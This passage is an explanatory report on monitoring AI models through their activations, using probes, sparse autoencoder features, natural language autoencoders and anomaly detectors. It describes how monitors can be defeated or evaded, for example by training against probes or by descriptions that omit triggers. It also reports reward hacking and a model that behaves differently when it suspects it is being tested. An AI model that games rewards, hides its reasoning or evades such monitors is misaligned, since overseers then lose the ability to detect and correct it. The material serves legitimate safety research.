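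Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) used the subtraction method on simple, artificial coding examples to find a direction for reward hacking (earning a reward through a shortcut, such as copying the answer key). The internet texts that most activated this direction included one about computers designed to do well on speed tests and another about an image-translation system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. This suggests that the direction represents something broader than bad code. Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases missed by language models that read the written reasoning, and generalize well beyond their training data. The company sells interpretability tools, so an independent test would be valuable.

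At least one large monitoring system already uses probes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. *Rogue AI Agents*, a forum post, adds that the probes inspect activity at every token the model produces and escalate worrying signals.

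The main reason to put probes at the start is that they add almost no computation, because the model has already computed the activations they read. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers needs 4,096 multiplications per word-piece, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a research digest, notes that using a separate language model as the monitor can double the cost of running a system if the monitor is about as capable as the model it monitors.

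A probe detects only the property in its training labels, or something that happened to accompany that property. If all the deceptive examples in its training data were fictional, it may have learned to detect fiction. A probe can also fail when someone tries to defeat it. Henry cites an experiment in which Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though this required either access to the probe or control over the model's training. A developer who trains a model to avoid setting off a probe has that control, and might unintentionally teach the model to evade it.

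### Probes compared with features and neurons

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared probes that use SAE features with ordinary probes on raw activations for detecting harmful intent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the SAE probes mostly did not cope better with kinds of text that were missing from their training data. The team had expected them to, because a probe that uses only a few named features is easier to check, and a reviewer could remove any features that seem irrelevant.

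The result is less surprising because an SAE's features are calculated from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and they may contain less. Features could still help if they made the relevant information easier to learn from a few examples. Mallagundla and Patel found an advantage of this kind, since their topic classifiers had to be several times larger to do as well on raw activations as on features. But they measured how large a classifier needs to be, which is different from how well it works on unfamiliar text.

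Nanda, Engels and colleagues conclude that SAEs are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and that researchers who already know what they want to detect should build a labelled dataset. That seems right for monitoring too. A developer who has never imagined a kind of misbehaviour can't label examples of it, but might notice an odd SAE feature.

However, reading the features of a long conversation is laborious. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and that many of the features concern syntax or particular words. Its proposed remedy, still preliminary, is to average the residual stream over a whole turn of the conversation and train an SAE on the averages.

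In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic. The strongest feature of the averaged version was about incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what a monitor needs. A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But the right turn out of ten could be identified from the averaged features only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary ones.

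Averaging also dilutes brief signals. If a feature has strength 10 on one word-piece and 0 on the other 999 in a turn, its average is 0.01. A monitor that used only averages could easily miss one dishonest step in a long task.

A developer can also build a detector without labelled examples by searching neurons' descriptions for relevant words, such as "weapons", and watching the neurons that match. In the Shone and Dunlap results mentioned earlier, such detectors did better than keyword search but worse than trained classifiers, so the method is useful when labels are scarce. But choosing neurons by their descriptions excludes every undescribed neuron, while a probe can use any neuron that helps.

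### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder translates an activation into ordinary sentences, so nobody has to choose a property in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built one from two language models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The first, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone.

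In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, researchers train the pair of models on activations collected by running the monitored model on a large amount of text. They score the pair on how closely each reconstruction matches the original activation, then use reinforcement learning to adjust both models to raise the score. The early descriptions are uninformative and the reconstructions poor, but both improve. The researchers don't give the verbalizer a definition of a good description, but to raise the score, it has to include whatever the reconstructor needs.

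Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to audit models, and Anthropic has used it in pre-release testing to investigate what Claude "thinks but doesn't say". Viswanath's experiment, described earlier, is a useful check because the concept was added artificially, so the right answer was known. An autoencoder of this kind identified the concept almost every time, though natural signals may be harder to read.

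A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls descriptions "plausible" rather than "true" because there is no independent record of what the model was computing. If the text is a baking recipe and the description mentions dogs, the description is probably wrong, but the study still doesn't call it false, because the model might have been representing dogs for some reason.

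A plausible description can mislead a monitor in at least three ways. One is by omission. Suppose every activation is (10, 0), except that a trigger phrase in one text out of a thousand makes it (10, 1). If the description never mentions the trigger, the reconstructor can return (10, 0) every time. Its squared error is then 1 on the trigger texts and 0 on the others, or 0.001 on average, compared with a squared length of about 100. Mentioning the trigger would reduce the average error by only 0.001% of the squared length, so training does very little to encourage it. SAEs have much the same weakness.

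The verbalizer can also add details that aren't in the activation. If a sentence doesn't affect the reconstruction, the score stays the same whether the sentence is true or invented. A reader can't tell which sentences affect it, but researchers can delete one and see whether the reconstruction gets worse.

The verbalizer's description can still include inferences that the activation doesn't represent. If an activation represents an executive, an affair and a planned shutdown, a capable verbalizer might write that the monitored model is considering blackmail, even if it isn't. A powerful probe can mislead in the same way, by learning to compute the answer itself. Researchers could check by changing the sentence about blackmail, running both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and adding the difference between the two reconstructions to the monitored model's activations.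 If the model's behaviour then changed as the edited sentence implied, the description would be more credible.

The compute required limits how widely a monitor can use such descriptions. If each were 100 tokens long, describing every activation at a single layer would require generating 100 times as much text as the model's reply. Running the autoencoder only when a probe that needs little compute has raised an alarm would solve this, but the autoencoder would then not be run on the cases the probe missed.

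### Flagging unusual activity

Anomaly detection works without labels or descriptions. The monitor learns what a model's internal activity looks like on trusted inputs and flags new activity that differs. This method extends integrity checks, which compare a component with a record of its normal behaviour, to the whole network.

Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, proposed an ambitious version in 2022 called mechanistic anomaly detection. Researchers would find an explanation for why a model produces its usual outputs on trusted inputs, then check whether the same explanation accounts for its output on a new input. For example, a security system normally reports that a diamond is safe because the diamond is visible to the camera. If someone tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the system makes the same report for a different reason. The explanation could be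 a mathematical object that no person can read, so the proposal doesn't depend on describing each component.

Experiments have mostly used a simpler substitute, which measures how far an activation is from the usual ones. Suppose that on trusted texts the first number averages 10 with a standard deviation of 5, the second averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two vary independently. The squared distance is then

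distance² = ((first − 10) / 5)² + (second / 0.1)²

The activation (10, 1) has a squared distance of 100, while (15, 0) has a squared distance of 1. The detector flags the hidden signal and not the harmless variation, the opposite of what the subtraction probe did. This works because the detector measures each number relative to how much that number normally varies, so even a small number can produce a large distance.

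This advantage shrinks in a real activation. With 4,096 independent, normally distributed numbers, the squared distance averages 4,096 on ordinary texts and has a standard deviation of about 90. A hidden signal that pushes one number ten standard deviations from its mean adds about 100, hardly more than the usual variation. If the threshold allows 1% false alarms, the detector catches only about 10% of such signals.

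A detector that looked for the most unusual number would do much better here. At the same false-alarm rate, its threshold would be only about 4.7 standard deviations, so a signal of ten standard deviations in one number would be obvious. But the same signal spread evenly over 100 numbers would move each by one standard deviation, and this detector would almost always miss it. Choosing a detector therefore requires a guess about whether a problem will be concentrated or spread out, even though nobody has to identify the problem in advance.

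Results so far are mixed. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI tested detectors on models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. The detectors worked well on some tasks and poorly on others.

Anomaly detectors also have trouble telling strange activity from harmful activity. A harmless text in a rare language might look very unusual. Like integrity checks, these detectors treat any misbehaviour that was there from the start as normal.

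### Reconstruction error as a warning

The size of an SAE's reconstruction error is a kind of anomaly signal that a feature-based monitor can calculate at almost no extra cost. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, use it to decide when to trust an SAE's features. They worked with CLIP, a model that matches images with text labels, and tried to improve its accuracy by amplifying the features that were already active in each image. In their method the new activation is

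new activation = x + α(x − b) + αε

where x is the original activation, b is the SAE's constant, α sets the strength of the change, and ε is the reconstruction minus the original. The method amplifies whatever makes the image distinctive, along with the SAE's mistake. If the mistake is large, the change can do harm. Chatzoudis and colleagues therefore calculate the fraction of variance unexplained for each image and leave the activation alone when it is too high.

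A monitor could apply the same rule. When the error is large, it would flag its features as unreliable for this text and send the text to another check, rather than treat the absence of a worrying feature as evidence of safety.

The rule works only for large errors. Suppose the average activation is (5, 0), and the SAE reconstructs the activation (10, s) as (10, 0). The fraction unexplained is then s² / (25 + s²), which is about 4% when s is 1 and doesn't reach 20% until s is 2.5. In the earlier example, the later unit fires when s exceeds 0.5, so a monitor that accepted errors of up to 20% would miss the unit firing when s is between 0.5 and 2.5.

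A fixed limit would also tend to flag the same kinds of text repeatedly, because SAEs of different sizes mostly reconstruct the same passages poorly. Engels and colleagues found that the error's size is largely predictable, so a better alarm might compare the error with its predicted size. For example, an error of 6 where the formula predicts 2 is more suspicious than an error of 10 where it predicts 10.

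A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the features are useful. Chatzoudis and colleagues found that the features most important for reconstructing an image aren't necessarily the ones that help classify it. A monitor can use the size of the error to detect that something is missing, but not to confirm that everything relevant is present.

### The cost of false alarms

Each of these monitors produces a score, and someone has to decide which scores justify an investigation. Suppose a developer checks 1,000,000 transcripts, 10 of which are harmful, with a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones. It raises 9 true alerts regardless of its false-alarm rate, but that rate determines how long reviewers take to find them. The review times below assume five minutes per alert.

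| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% | 834 hours |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 100 | 8% | 9 hours |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, reviewers would see more than a thousand false alerts for every true one and would probably stop reading them carefully. At 0.01%, one person could check all 109 alerts in little more than a day. Goodfire mentions that a recent Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts, so a 1% rate would have produced about 4.8 million false alerts.

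The same monitor is far more useful for common behaviour. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs when it tested three open models on three benchmarks. If 500,000 of a million runs involve reward hacking, a monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 450,000 true alerts and 5,000 false ones. Good results on reward hacking therefore don't show that a probe could find a rare attempt at sabotage.

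A false-alarm rate of 0.01% is difficult to achieve for a monitor that checks every word-piece. If a transcript has 1,000 word-pieces and any one of them can raise the alarm, the rate per word-piece has to be about one in ten million, assuming the errors are independent. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster on neighbouring word-pieces, so the requirement is less strict. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a developer would need to test about 30,000 harmless transcripts without a single false alarm.

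Checking in stages is cheaper. Suppose a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate passes its 10,009 alerts to a slower reviewer, which recognises 90% of the true ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the others. About 8 true alerts and 100 false ones reach a human, which is almost as good as a single monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. The reviewer reads only 1% of the transcripts. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that combining probes and classifiers can reduce both cost and errors.

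This calculation assumes that the reviewer doesn't share the probe's mistakes. If stories about liars set off the probe and half of them also fool the reviewer, about 5,000 false alerts will get through. Henry quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind making a related point about misses, that interpretability adds value to a set of defences "so long as it has some signal and is de-correlated". If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful cases, both will miss 1% of cases if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones.

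### How much of a model to cover

The most demanding position is that safety requires full decomposition, which means breaking a model into interpretable components and explaining how they work together. The case for it is that only a complete account could justify saying that a model contains no harmful mechanism, since a monitor that raises no alarm shows only that its own test found nothing.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues think full decomposition is far out of reach. They point to superposition, especially across layers, and to the way models compensate for ablated components. They also see no sign that the approximation error in learned dictionaries will disappear, which is consistent with the lower limit that Engels and colleagues estimated for one layer of Gemma 2. AI agents add complexity because they use tools and work over many turns. The team doesn't want everyone to abandon full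 decomposition, but regards it as one of several approaches that might work and would judge it by its results on practical tasks.

The main example is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Henry's summary of Anthropic's report, the model took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios, but its output expressed suspicion of a test in more than 80% of them. Anthropic's researchers then found directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent this suspicion and steered the model away from them. One direction was the difference between the activations for a sentence calling the scenario fictional and a sentence calling it real. With some directions, the model took the harmful action in 8% to 9% of cases, though most settings gave 5% or less. Steering with random directions had no such effect.

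Nanda, Engels and colleagues stress that sparse autoencoders, despite years of research, didn't beat a direction obtained from a single pair of prompts. The researchers' partial understanding of the model was enough to show that the original score of zero was misleading. This is good evidence that useful safety work doesn't have to wait for a complete description, but it doesn't settle whether partial methods can rule out dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

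The pragmatic view dates from December 2025, before the evidence that most neurons have a main function. That evidence makes a full account look more achievable, since a description based on neurons has no reconstruction error. But a list of neurons and their functions would still omit a few per cent of the neurons, and it wouldn't explain how they combine.

Anthropic's interpretability team, long associated with full decomposition, has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Lindsey cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that developers need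 to investigate real incidents, whose causes often depend on what the model was representing when it acted.

Lindsey writes that because a model's written reasoning may become less informative, it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect its activations directly. The team has also invested significantly in investigating incidents of unwanted behaviour and publicly explaining their causes.
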